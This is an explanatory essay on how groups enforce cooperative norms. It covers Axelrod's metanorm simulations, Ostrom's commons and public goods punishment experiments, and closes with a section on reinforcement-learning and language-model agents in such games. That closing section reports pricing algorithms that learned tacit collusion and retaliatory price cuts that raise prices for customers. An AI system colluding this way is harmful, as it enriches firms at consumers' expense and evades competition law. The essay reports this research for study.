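They trace the collapse to the norm's own success. When players have very little boldness, they defect only if they are almost certain that nobody will see. A player who sees such a defection can safely ignore it, because other players are just as unlikely to notice his silence. If the other 18 potential punishers are all fully vengeful and each has a 2 per cent chance of noticing his silence, he expects to lose 3.24 by staying silent, more than the 2 he saves by not punishing. If the chance is 1 per cent, he expects to lose only 1.62, so he does better to stay silent. Vengefulness then declines, defection becomes safer, and eventually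 the norm fails.

When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm, surprisingly, held in almost all runs. Players then defected often and visibly enough for those who tolerated it to be punished. A norm that people seldom break may be more fragile than it looks, because its enforcers have few violations to punish.

Axelrod's penalties were also very large. A player could gain 3 from defecting in a round, but could lose up to 171 for it and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo reduced the penalty for silence from 9 to 0.9 and the loss to whoever imposes it from 2 to 0.2, the norm quickly collapsed. They thought these smaller values more realistic, and quoted Yamagishi and Takahashi's remark that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues for not complaining.

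Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod’s Model*, find this test unfair. A player who punishes a defector loses 2, but one who stays silent now loses only 0.9 for each person who objects, so enforcement can be expected to fail. This is true, but if the same imbalance exists in most offices, metanorms probably do little to make people arrive at meetings on time.

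Their more serious criticism concerns what happens when nobody defects. Under Axelrod's rule, players who score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies. When nobody defects, every player scores zero and the standard deviation is also zero, so everyone qualifies. The program makes two copies of everybody and then discards half at random, so vengefulness can fall by chance. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the rule so that each player leaves one copy in this situation. With that change, 12.8 per cent of their 1,000 long runs ended in collapse, compared with nearly 70 per cent in Galan and Izquierdo's version.

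Even the mutation rate matters, and in a complicated way. In Mahmoud and colleagues' million-generation simulations, eight of ten runs collapsed at a rate of about 0.005, and none did at 0.0001. So metanorms *can* solve the second-order problem, but the model doesn't show how often they do, because the result depends on details that correspond to nothing obvious in human life. Field evidence is also thin. *Social networks and the emergence of informal norms and metanorms* (2026) says that how metanorms emerge in temporary groups is still poorly understood.

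### Making enforcement pay

A group has less need of metanorms if its members gain from punishing people. In the two-person dilemma, a player already does better by refusing to cooperate with a cheat who is going to defect anyway. It is difficult to get people to refuse when the cheat harmed somebody else and might treat them well.

Bendor and Swistak's answer is a strategy they call conformity. A conformist cooperates with members in good standing and defects on those who have lost it. Members lose good standing by defecting on someone who has it or by cooperating with someone who doesn't. If Dan has cheated Bob, Ann must therefore refuse to cooperate with Dan or lose the cooperation of everyone else. Her reward for enforcing the norm is that others keep cooperating with her, which they want to do anyway because it is worth 3 a round to them.

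Ann does give something up if Dan would have been a good partner to her. She might prefer to earn 3 a round with him in secret, and he would gladly accept. Conformity therefore requires members to know how others have treated one another. Conformity is also hard to apply to the public goods game, where a player who withholds tokens hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider. The group would need separate dealings from which it could exclude the free rider.

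The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn describes another kind of enforcer, the hypocrite, who makes others follow a norm that he breaks himself. In the public goods game, Dan can profit from enforcing the norm even though he would lose by following it. Contributing 20 tokens would cost him 12. But if he spends 5 tokens on punishing Ann and she contributes in the next round, he receives 8 from her contribution, a gain of 3.

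A group of hypocrites could still end up with a working norm. If all four players threatened to punish anyone who withheld tokens, and all believed the threats, everyone would contribute and earn 32, although nobody would have contributed voluntarily. But if some players can ignore punishment, they can force others to contribute while keeping their own tokens, so most of the norm's benefits go to them.

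Axelrod simulated a conflict in which strength of this kind mattered. He divided the players into a group of 20, who lost only 3 when punished, and a group of 10, who lost 9. Each player's defections hurt only the other group. The larger group's advantages helped it keep the smaller one in check only if there were metanorms. Without them, even the dominant group failed to solve its own second-order problem, because its members left the punishing to one another, and both groups defected freely.

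Axelrod suggests two other reasons why someone might enforce a norm without a reward from the group. One person may have enough at stake to enforce the norm alone, as a powerful country sometimes does to protect an international rule. Others, whom Axelrod calls "self-righteous busy bodies", may enjoy enforcing norms. He says they tend to be unpopular with people who enjoy an occasional defection.

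### Paying for enforcement together

A group can also pay for sanctions out of a common fund. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested whether people would contribute to one in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986), an experiment with 48 groups of four. Players faced a social dilemma in which they could keep their money or give it up to benefit the others. Some groups could also pay into a punishment fund, which the experimenter used to reduce the earnings of whoever had given the least to the others. That player lost the amount in the fund in one version and three times as much in another.

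Many players paid into the fund, although a purely selfish player might have left that to others, just as Ann might wait for Bob and Cara. The stronger sanction increased cooperation. Players who distrusted others cooperated less without a strong sanction but were especially willing to pay for one. Yamagishi concluded that people who see that voluntary cooperation will fail may support a system that compels everyone, including themselves, to cooperate.

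The fund made enforcement easier than usual because nobody had to find the offender or face his anger, and the experimenter always carried out the penalty. The penalty fell only on the lowest contributor, so a player could escape it by giving slightly more than one other person. This could lead players to compete to give more, but they could also all give the same small amount so that nobody was lowest.

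Modern states use taxes to pay officials who punish violations, so enforcement no longer depends on volunteers. Axelrod thinks informal norms are best at preventing many small offences that people can easily punish, while laws are best at preventing rare, serious ones. Laws also need social support, as the failure of Prohibition in the United States showed.

Taxpayers may refuse to pay, but this is a smaller problem than the original one. Suppose a guard could keep all four players contributing in the public goods game for a wage of 4 tokens a round. Each player would owe 1 token and gain 12 from universal contribution. Refusing to pay the guard would save a player only 1 token, so a penalty slightly larger than that would be enough to collect the wage.

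Communities can organise enforcement without a state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom examined irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and pastures whose users had made their own rules. In the ones that lasted, the monitors were usually users or people accountable to them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, an official who caught villagers grazing more cows than their quota could fine them and keep half the fine.

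Some rules let people monitor each other with almost no extra effort. When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the farmer whose turn is ending would like a few more minutes, but the next farmer is already there waiting. The person best placed to see a violation is also the one it would hurt most, so the volunteer's dilemma hardly arises.

A monitor who keeps part of the fines has a reason to work hard, but also a reason to accuse innocent people. A monitor on a fixed wage has less reason to do either and may take bribes. Ostrom's emphasis on accountability addresses both dangers, but it requires the users to watch the monitor. That is probably easier than watching everybody, as long as they know the rules and can dismiss him.

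The long-lasting communities also tended to use graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for serious or repeated offences. The first penalty can be smaller than the gain from violating, and so fail to deter a single offence. If Dan lost only 3 tokens for his first offence and 15 for each later one, he would gain 9 by free riding once. But a small penalty is easier to impose, is less likely to anger someone who made an honest mistake, and warns him that later penalties will be larger. It also shows the others that somebody is checking, which makes them more confident that they are not the only ones obeying.

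Ostrom compared communities that had succeeded with others that had failed, and did not assign their rules at random. Many of the successful communities had stable populations whose members expected to live beside one another for decades. This gave them other reasons to behave well and to rebuke those who didn't, so it is hard to tell how much the monitors and fines contributed to their success.

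## Experiments on whether punishment leaves groups better off

Experimenters can choose at random which groups may punish their members, which Ostrom couldn't do with the rules of Swiss villages. Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer, because punishers spend money and their targets lose it. A researcher who measures only contributions will miss these losses.

### What punishment has to earn back

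In the four-player public goods game, the group's total rises by 12 tokens a round when Dan contributes his 20 tokens instead of keeping them. Suppose again that Ann spends 5 tokens to take 15 from him as punishment, and that he contributes in every later round. The punishment destroys 20 tokens. The table compares the group's total earnings with what they would have been if nobody had punished Dan.

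| Rounds in which Dan has contributed since the punishment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in the group's total** | −20 | −8 | +4 | +16 | +28 |

Dan has to contribute for two rounds before the group recovers the cost of the punishment. Ann gets her money back after one round, when Dan is still 27 tokens behind. A person can therefore gain by punishing someone even when the group loses.

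If Bob also spends five tokens punishing Dan, not knowing that Ann is doing the same, they destroy 40 tokens between them, and the group needs four rounds to recover the loss. The group cannot recover any tokens lost to punishment in the last round.

Punishment costs the group least when the threat alone is enough, which is the case Ullmann-Margalit and Coleman had in mind. If Dan expects punishment and contributes from the start, nobody spends anything on punishment and the group gains 12 tokens every round. But players who have just met in a laboratory have no reason to expect punishment until they see some, so somebody may have to pay to punish before the others believe the threat.

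### Fines and conversation

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested fines in a game about a shared resource. Players divided their tokens between a safe investment and a common pool, which worked like a fishery: the more the group put in, the less each token returned. Each player was tempted to put in too much. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarises the results for groups whose members had 25 tokens each per round, as percentages of the most they could have earned:

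| What the players could do | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither talk nor fine one another** | −3 | −3 |
| **Fine one another** | 39 | Gain wiped out |
| **Talk before every round** | 62 | 62 |
| **Talk once, then fine one another** | 85 | 69 |

Players paid a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. They fined one another more when the fee was low and when the fine was large relative to the fee. They mostly fined people who had put too much into the pool. But a few players who had been fined took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" on players with low investments, whom they suspected of having fined them.

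When players could fine each other but not talk, they changed their behaviour but ended up no richer. They did much better when they could talk but not impose fines, although nothing bound them to what they agreed. They didn't know who had broken an agreement, so they scolded the culprit without naming anyone. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Such scolding is also a sanction, but one that takes no money from anyone, and it was often enough to make people keep to the agreement again.

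The researchers also invited experienced players back and let them decide whether to have fines and how large the fines should be. Four of the six groups made an agreement. They earned 93 per cent of the maximum and broke their agreements only 4 per cent of the time. The two groups that made no agreement earned 56 per cent. The groups chose for themselves whether to make an agreement, so part of the difference may be that people who cooperate easily also reach agreements easily.

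### Strangers, partners and time

Fehr and Gächter added punishment to their public goods game but did not let players talk. After each round, players saw what the others had contributed and could give each of them up to ten points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. A lone free rider with 44 tokens would have 30.8 left after receiving three points, less than the 32 he would get by contributing. The punishment would destroy 17.2 tokens, the 13.2 he lost plus the 4 that three points cost the punisher, which is not much less than in Ann's case.

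Some players stayed in the same group for ten rounds, and others changed groups after every round. When nobody could punish, between 53 and 75 per cent of players contributed nothing in the last round. When players could punish, average contributions ranged from 50 to 95 per cent of the tokens, and in the fixed groups 82.5 per cent of players contributed all their tokens in the last round. A selfish player has no reason to spend money on punishment when the game is about to end, but the players in these groups contributed anyway, perhaps because they didn't expect one another to be that selfish.

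The version of the article published in 2000 reports that the fixed groups earned less with punishment than without it in the first few rounds, and more later on. The table about Dan shows the same pattern of an early loss followed by a slow recovery.

In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) made sure that no two players met more than once, so punishers could never profit if a free rider later contributed more. Many players still punished free riders, and contributions rose.

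If the costs of punishment come before its benefits, groups should gain more from it in a longer game. Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), with groups of three that played for either 10 or 50 rounds. Punishment raised contributions in both cases. Over 10 rounds, groups that could punish earned no more than those that could not, but over 50 rounds they earned more. Once players were used to contributing, they needed little punishment to continue.

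People may also have to learn that sanctions are worth having. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose before each of 30 rounds between a community without sanctions and one whose members could punish and reward one another. Only about a third chose the community with sanctions at first, but by the end more than nine in ten were in it, and they contributed nearly everything. Yamagishi's distrustful players, who paid for a strong sanction, had also been willing to live under one.

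This result is good evidence that people can come to prefer sanctions once they have seen both communities at work, but weaker evidence about what would happen if someone imposed sanctions on a whole population. The first people to choose the sanctioning community were volunteers, and those who arrived later joined a group whose members were already contributing and punishing free riders.

### Retaliation and antisocial punishment

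Punishers in Fehr and Gächter's experiments were anonymous, which protected them from retaliation. Outside the laboratory, someone who shouts at a queue-jumper has no such protection. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, let players punish whoever had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, contributions broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

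The accounting helps to explain why. If Ann spends five tokens punishing Dan and he spends five punishing her back, they destroy 40 tokens between them, and Dan has to contribute for four rounds before the group is better off. Ann herself loses 20 tokens, instead of the 5 she would lose if Dan didn't retaliate. She would gain only 8 from one round of his contributions, so she will usually do better to leave him alone.

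Players also punish others who contributed at least as much as they did, which is called antisocial punishment. If Dan, who contributes nothing, spends five tokens to punish Ann, who contributes everything, his punishment destroys 20 tokens, as hers did. But it gives her no reason to contribute more, and if she stops contributing, the group loses another 12 tokens a round.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter measured how common antisocial punishment is in *Antisocial Punishment across Societies* (2008). Sixteen groups of participants in cities around the world played the same four-player game. Each player had 20 tokens, and each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. With punishment available, players contributed an average of 18 tokens in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens. Before any losses from punishment, those contributions would give each player about 31 tokens a round in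 Boston and 23 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common in places with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law.

*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) casts doubt on the usual explanation of antisocial punishment, which is that free riders take revenge on contributors they suspect of having punished them. Eight of the sixteen participant pools had low or moderate contributions and a lot of antisocial punishment, but players clearly punished more after just being punished in only two of those eight, Samara and Seoul. Five of the most cooperative pools, including Boston and Zurich, showed the same pattern.

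The researchers then ran their own experiment with 192 students in Haifa. Players who never met the same person twice spent about as much on punishing contributors as players in fixed groups did. If revenge were the motive, they should have punished contributors less, since they could never punish the person who had punished them.

What looks like spite may often be conformism. Many players punished anyone who contributed a different amount from themselves, whether more or less, and hardly any punished only the generous. The reanalysis of the city data gives these shares for Boston and Athens:

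| Whom the player punished | Boston | Athens |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 41% | 11% |
| **Only low contributors** | 45% | 10% |
| **Both low and high contributors** | 10% | 55% |

If this reading is right, many of the Athenian players were enforcing a norm that others should contribute the same amount as they did. Such a norm can keep a group's contributions low just as firmly as another norm can keep them high.

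The same study supports the idea that the threat of punishment can account for much of the rise in contributions. Across the sixteen pools, the players who punished only free riders, and those who punished nobody, raised their contributions as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had been punished. This first-round jump was larger than all their later increases together. The threat may not explain all of it, however, because contributions in public goods games often jump when the experimenter simply restarts the game.

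### Three hundred and sixty versions of one game

By 2008, researchers had found that punishment could help or harm groups. But their experiments differed in group size, number of rounds and the price of punishment, so nobody could say which difference mattered most. In *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) varied 14 features of the game at once, using 7,100 participants and 360 experimental conditions.

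*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a preprint, describes experiments in which groups of 2 to 20 players played for 1 to 30 rounds. In some groups players could chat, and in some they could reward one another. In some games players started with their 20 coins and opted in by contributing to the common fund, while in others the coins started in the fund and players opted out by withdrawing them. Some games let players contribute any amount, and others only everything or nothing. The researchers also varied the return on contributions, the cost and impact of punishment, and what players could see of one another's earnings.

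The researchers matched each version of the game that allowed punishment to an otherwise identical version that didn't. In the first wave, which was meant to find patterns, they spread 320 conditions evenly over the range of possible games and aimed to run each once. To check those patterns in the second wave, they picked 20 new pairs at random, announced them in advance, and ran each version with 8 to 12 groups.

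They compared these different games by normalised efficiency, which is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody contributes everything, with no punishments or rewards in either case. In the four-player game, the group earns 80 tokens in the first case and 128 in the second. Three contributors and one free rider earn 116, so their efficiency is (116 − 80)/(128 − 80) = 0.75. If Ann then spends five tokens on punishing Dan, the total drops to 96 and efficiency to 0.33, although contributions have not changed.

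On average, punishment raised contributions and lowered efficiency:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributions, first wave** | 73% | 80% |
| **Contributions, second wave** | 74% | 82% |
| **Efficiency, first wave** | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| **Efficiency, second wave** | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The loss in the second wave is small enough that chance could just about explain it, but there is no sign of an average gain. In the four-player game, a rise of seven percentage points in contributions would add about 3.4 tokens a round to the group's total. Each token spent on punishment reduces that total by four, so the players could spend only 0.84 of a token a round between them before the group was worse off.

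The players already contributed nearly three quarters of their coins without punishment, so many of these groups were far from the general defection that makes the case for sanctions strongest.

### How much the effect varied

In the published abstract, the effects vary widely around the averages, ranging from a 43 per cent improvement in welfare to a 44 per cent reduction. These are proportional changes in efficiency, and some are better supported than others.

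The 43 per cent gain, from 0.56 to 0.80, comes from the first wave. That wave had so few groups for each condition that the researchers sorted similar games into 20 clusters and compared average efficiency with and without punishment in each. Punishment lowered efficiency in 15 clusters and raised it in 5. Only two of the 20 estimates, one in each direction, were more than twice their standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling an effect from noise.

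In the second wave, which is more reliable, the best result was a gain of 29 per cent, from 0.63 to 0.81, and the worst was a loss of 44 per cent, from 0.72 to 0.40. Even these are the highest and lowest of 20 estimates, so they are probably due partly to chance. The researchers calculate that real differences between the games account for a little over a third of the variation in the second wave, and sampling error for the rest. Whether punishment helps or harms does seem to depend on the game, but the true range of effects is probably narrower than the headline figures.

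### What predicted the effect

The researchers used the first wave to train statistical models that predict a group's efficiency with punishment from the features of its game and its efficiency without punishment. A prediction higher than the group's efficiency without punishment indicates that punishment will help. The best model was a form of linear regression that also includes interactions between pairs of features.

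To find out how much each feature mattered, the researchers shuffled its values among the 20 new experiments to give the model false information about it, then measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error after shuffling | Predicted effect on groups that can punish |
|---|---|---|
| **Players can chat** | 60% | Better |
| **Coins start in the common fund** | 18% | Depends on whether players can contribute part of their coins |
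| **More rounds** | 11.5% | Better if players can chat |
| **Players can reward one another** | 4.6% | Better |
| **Force of punishment relative to its price** | Close to zero | No clear effect |

Chat mattered more than three times as much as any other factor and ranked first in all five models, while the other rankings varied. The importance of chat fits what Ostrom, Walker and Gardner found with their fines. Players who can talk can say what they expect of one another, agree on who deserves punishment, and avoid punishing Dan twice or letting him off. The experiment shows that chat helped, but not which of these things players used it for.

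Alsobay and colleagues found that longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat, and that the benefit was smaller when players could see one another's earnings. This seems to conflict with Gächter, Renner and Sefton's finding that punishment leaves groups better off over 50 rounds, because their players could not talk. The two results may be compatible, since Alsobay and colleagues stopped at 30 rounds and averaged over many kinds of game, some with far larger groups, whereas the earlier experiment used one kind of game with groups of three.

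Starting the coins in the common fund improved results when players could withdraw any amount, but made them worse when players had to withdraw everything or nothing. When earnings were visible, the improvement was smaller and the harm was larger. The payoffs are the same whether players opt in or opt out, and no theory of norms discussed so far predicts these differences.

The last row of the table is the most surprising. A coin spent on punishment removed between one and four coins from its target, and a difference that large should affect whether punishment deters anyone. The researchers suggest that context matters more than the strength of the penalty, or that their model learnt accidental patterns in the first wave. Another possibility is that stronger punishment deters more free riding but also destroys more money each time someone uses it, so the two effects roughly cancel out in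 the group's total earnings.

Adding rewards to games with punishment improved results fairly consistently. Rewards can also create wealth, because in some games each coin spent on a reward gave the recipient 1.5 coins. In one game, 15 players used the chat to organise a ring in which they spent all their coins on rewarding one another. They earned 27 times what full contribution would have paid, and the researchers left the game out of the analysis.

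### The model against human forecasters

The researchers asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same 20 predictions as the model. Six of the academics had published papers on public goods games. The forecasters saw a description of each game and its average result without punishment, and then guessed the result with punishment.

The model was typically off by about 4.5 percentage points of efficiency. The academics' averaged guesses were off by about 6.5 points, and the public's by 6.4. Assuming that punishment never changed anything would have given an error of 7.1 points. None of the 553 forecasters beat the model by the researchers' measure of individual accuracy.

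The best member of the public did almost as well as the model, with an average score of −0.334 against −0.336 (lower is better). With only 20 games to predict, the model's lead over the academics' average was also just within the range that chance could produce. The model had learnt from 150 pairs of games in the same laboratory, with the same kind of participants, while the forecasters had no such results to study and typically spent under half a minute on each guess.

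The comparison shows that the effects of punishment follow patterns that a model can learn and apply to new games. It also suggests that knowing the literature on punishment didn't help the academics much. That literature had identified most of the relevant features, but it had done so one at a time, and a forecaster has to combine them.

### Norms that grew up outside the laboratory

In MIT Sloan's statement on the study, *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns of "a large gap" between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling. The participants came from online panels, and most were from the United States, Britain and Canada. The differences between Boston and Athens suggest that people elsewhere might use the same power to punish quite differently, because players bring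 the norms they grew up with into the laboratory.

Punishment also affects welfare differently outside the laboratory. When Ann punishes Dan, the group loses all 20 tokens to the experimenter. A real fine usually goes to somebody, as it did to the official who caught villagers overgrazing in Törbel. If Dan's 15 tokens went into a common fund, the punishment would destroy only Ann's 5, and one round of his contributions would more than make up for it. On the other hand, Dan gets 20 fresh tokens every round, however badly the others punish him, whereas a fisherman whose neighbours cut his nets has less to contribute the next day.

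Many sanctions outside the laboratory can't be measured in tokens. Fehr and Gächter quote a researcher's description of how British mining communities treated supporters of the "scab union" during the 1984 strike. People boycotted shops and cinemas and expelled the offenders from football teams, bands and choirs. Players in a laboratory don't belong to such groups together, and they lack the years of shared history that make expulsion painful and might let a community rely on a threat it rarely has to carry out. Experiments with strangers mostly measure how much people lose while a norm is being established. They could lose much less once the norm is old, but no one can observe how the same village would have fared without it.

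Experimenters decide in advance that contributing is good for the group. Alsobay and colleagues excluded from their analysis the few games in which the common fund returned no more than players put in. Outside experiments, groups also enforce harmful norms, such as duelling, and a sanction that increases compliance with such a norm makes the group worse off even if the punisher gives up nothing to impose it.

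## How AI agents respond to sanctions and use them

Ullmann-Margalit and Coleman both assume that people dislike penalties. We expect a player who has lost 15 tokens as a punishment to try to avoid being punished again. Whether an AI agent behaves this way depends on how its developers made it.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high ones. A penalty is a lower reward, so training discourages the conduct that led to it. In most experiments with agents run by large language models (LLMs), by contrast, the model only reads about its payoffs in a prompt. A penalty doesn't change the model itself, so the agent will avoid penalties only if the model's earlier training or its instructions lead it to act like someone who minds them.

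### Agents trained by reinforcement

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained agents to forage in a simulated world where one kind of berry was poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so agents had trouble learning which berry had harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry more successfully when it was taboo and other agents punished those who ate it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry improved results further, because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules.

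The poison mainly hurt the agent that ate it, so this taboo did not solve a prisoner's dilemma. It replaced a delayed harm with an immediate one, which is easier to learn from. The second taboo is a rare case of a pointless rule that helped, though the benefit came from agents that were still learning.

Vinitsky and colleagues (2023), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, let agents see every sanction in their group. Each agent had a component that learned to classify conduct as approved or disapproved, and a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punished. Norms emerged, and in some conditions they helped the group. But the built-in motive removes much of the second-order free-rider problem. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can learn what a group punishes, but weaker evidence that they would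 choose to punish when doing so left them worse off.

### Pricing algorithms that punish price cuts

Ullmann-Margalit thought the law was right to keep two competing firms in their prisoner's dilemma. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple learning programs can escape this dilemma on their own. They simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps updating its estimate of what each choice will earn in the long run. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they usually charged more than the competitive price.

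The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to the high price over the next several rounds. This retaliation usually made the original cut unprofitable. It is a milder penalty than defecting forever, and it allows cooperation to recover.

For the firms, this is a working cooperative rule backed by a sanction, but their customers pay for it. A regulator who looked only at the firms' profits would count the programs' cooperation as a success.

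Later researchers have disputed how much of this behaviour is deterrence. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argued that prices can also stay high because the programs explore too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. In that case, high prices don't depend on a threat of retaliation, and more exploration would lower them.

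Language models can reach high prices too, without the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on them quickly settled above the competitive level, partly because of concerns about starting a price war. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions substantially changed the prices, and wording also affects the results of most of the experiments with LLM agents that follow.

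### Whether penalties change what language models do

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave language models the public goods game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had used in their sixteen cities. The models played it for ten rounds, with punishment and without. All the models came from one family, Qwen 2.5, and ranged from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. These are the average contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens:

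| Model size (billions of parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| **1.5** | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| **3** | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| **7** | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| **14** | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| **32** | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Punishment raised human contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens, according to Teo. It lowered the models' contributions slightly at every size.

One reason may be that there was little decline in the models' contributions for punishment to prevent. Without punishment, people in the Swiss city of St. Gallen reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions mostly held steady or rose. The models also contributed about as much as usual in a round that the prompt described as the last. A threat of punishment can't change the behavior of players who don't adjust to past or expected events.

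The models did respond to one another, however. When Teo told the largest model what the other players would contribute, it contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token they contributed, much as people do. The smaller models responded less.

Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, and even its 32-billion-parameter version is small by current standards. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from five companies. Players in its game cannot punish each other, but they face a possible penalty whose probability the researchers could vary. The game therefore tests whether agents weigh an expected loss in the way the theory of sanctions assumes.

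Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to collect 120 units between them. Each round, a player can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units. If the group falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. If all players contribute an equal share of 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − *p*), which is 36 when *p* is 0.1 and only 4 when *p* is 0.9. Groups that care about average earnings should contribute nothing when *p* is below one half, and exactly enough to reach the target when it is above.

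Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules met the target in half their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent.

A player who dreads losing everything might reasonably pay 20 units to avoid even a small risk. That can't explain what happened when there was no risk at all, because contributions then benefited nobody. Four of the five models still made them. The researchers also tried a prompt that told each agent that nothing mattered to it except its own final payoff. The table gives average contributions per player over the whole game:

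| | No risk, original prompt | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Adding the selfish goal to the prompt stopped most of the pointless contributions. Removing words like "disaster" and "must" without adding the goal had little effect. Even with the goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little when the risk was low and an equal share when it was high.

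Ignorance of the payoffs doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers asked in separate questions whether contributing or keeping paid more on average, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they still contributed the same amount in the game.

If AI agents treat sanctions in the same way, doubling the chance of catching a violator might not change their behavior, even though the formula for sanctions gives that chance as much weight as the size of the penalty. Many of these agents would also comply with a contribution rule that had no penalty. Their compliance would then depend on the prompt, and a user could remove much of it by telling an agent to care only about its own payoff.

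Some newer models, unlike Teo's, take the end of the game into account. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. A group of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent met the target in only 11 of 30 games, whereas six Gemini agents always met it.

### Whether language models pay to punish

An agent can follow a rule without being willing to enforce it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested enforcement by adapting Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment, in which people chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose a community and decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The researchers multiplied each community's contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members.

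Members of the sanctioning community could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The agents couldn't talk, and the researchers reshuffled their names every round, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge on a particular player.

The last five models in the table are "reasoning" models, which produce a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. Each player earns 52 tokens in a round if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes.

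| | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning community | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People (Gürerk and colleagues)** | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | not given |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning effort** | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
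| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The reasoning models contributed less, and o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions. Its explanations often resembled a game theory textbook. One was that the community without sanctions had no means of encouraging cooperation, so o1-mini should free-ride. However, o3-mini at high effort, also a reasoning model, contributed almost as much as GPT-4o, which is not one. That result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run.

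People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt whether the models understand deterrence. But rewarding preserves more tokens, because a reward in this game only moves a token from one player to another, while each token spent on punishment destroys four.

Without punishment, a group's average earnings would be 40 plus 0.6 times its average contribution. Llama's groups would have earned 51.2 but earned 46.8, so punishment reduced their gains from cooperation by more than a third. GPT-4o contributed five tokens less than Llama on average but hardly ever punished, and its groups earned the most. The groups using o3-mini at high effort contributed 12.6 tokens each and earned less than the 40 they would have earned by contributing nothing and punishing nobody.

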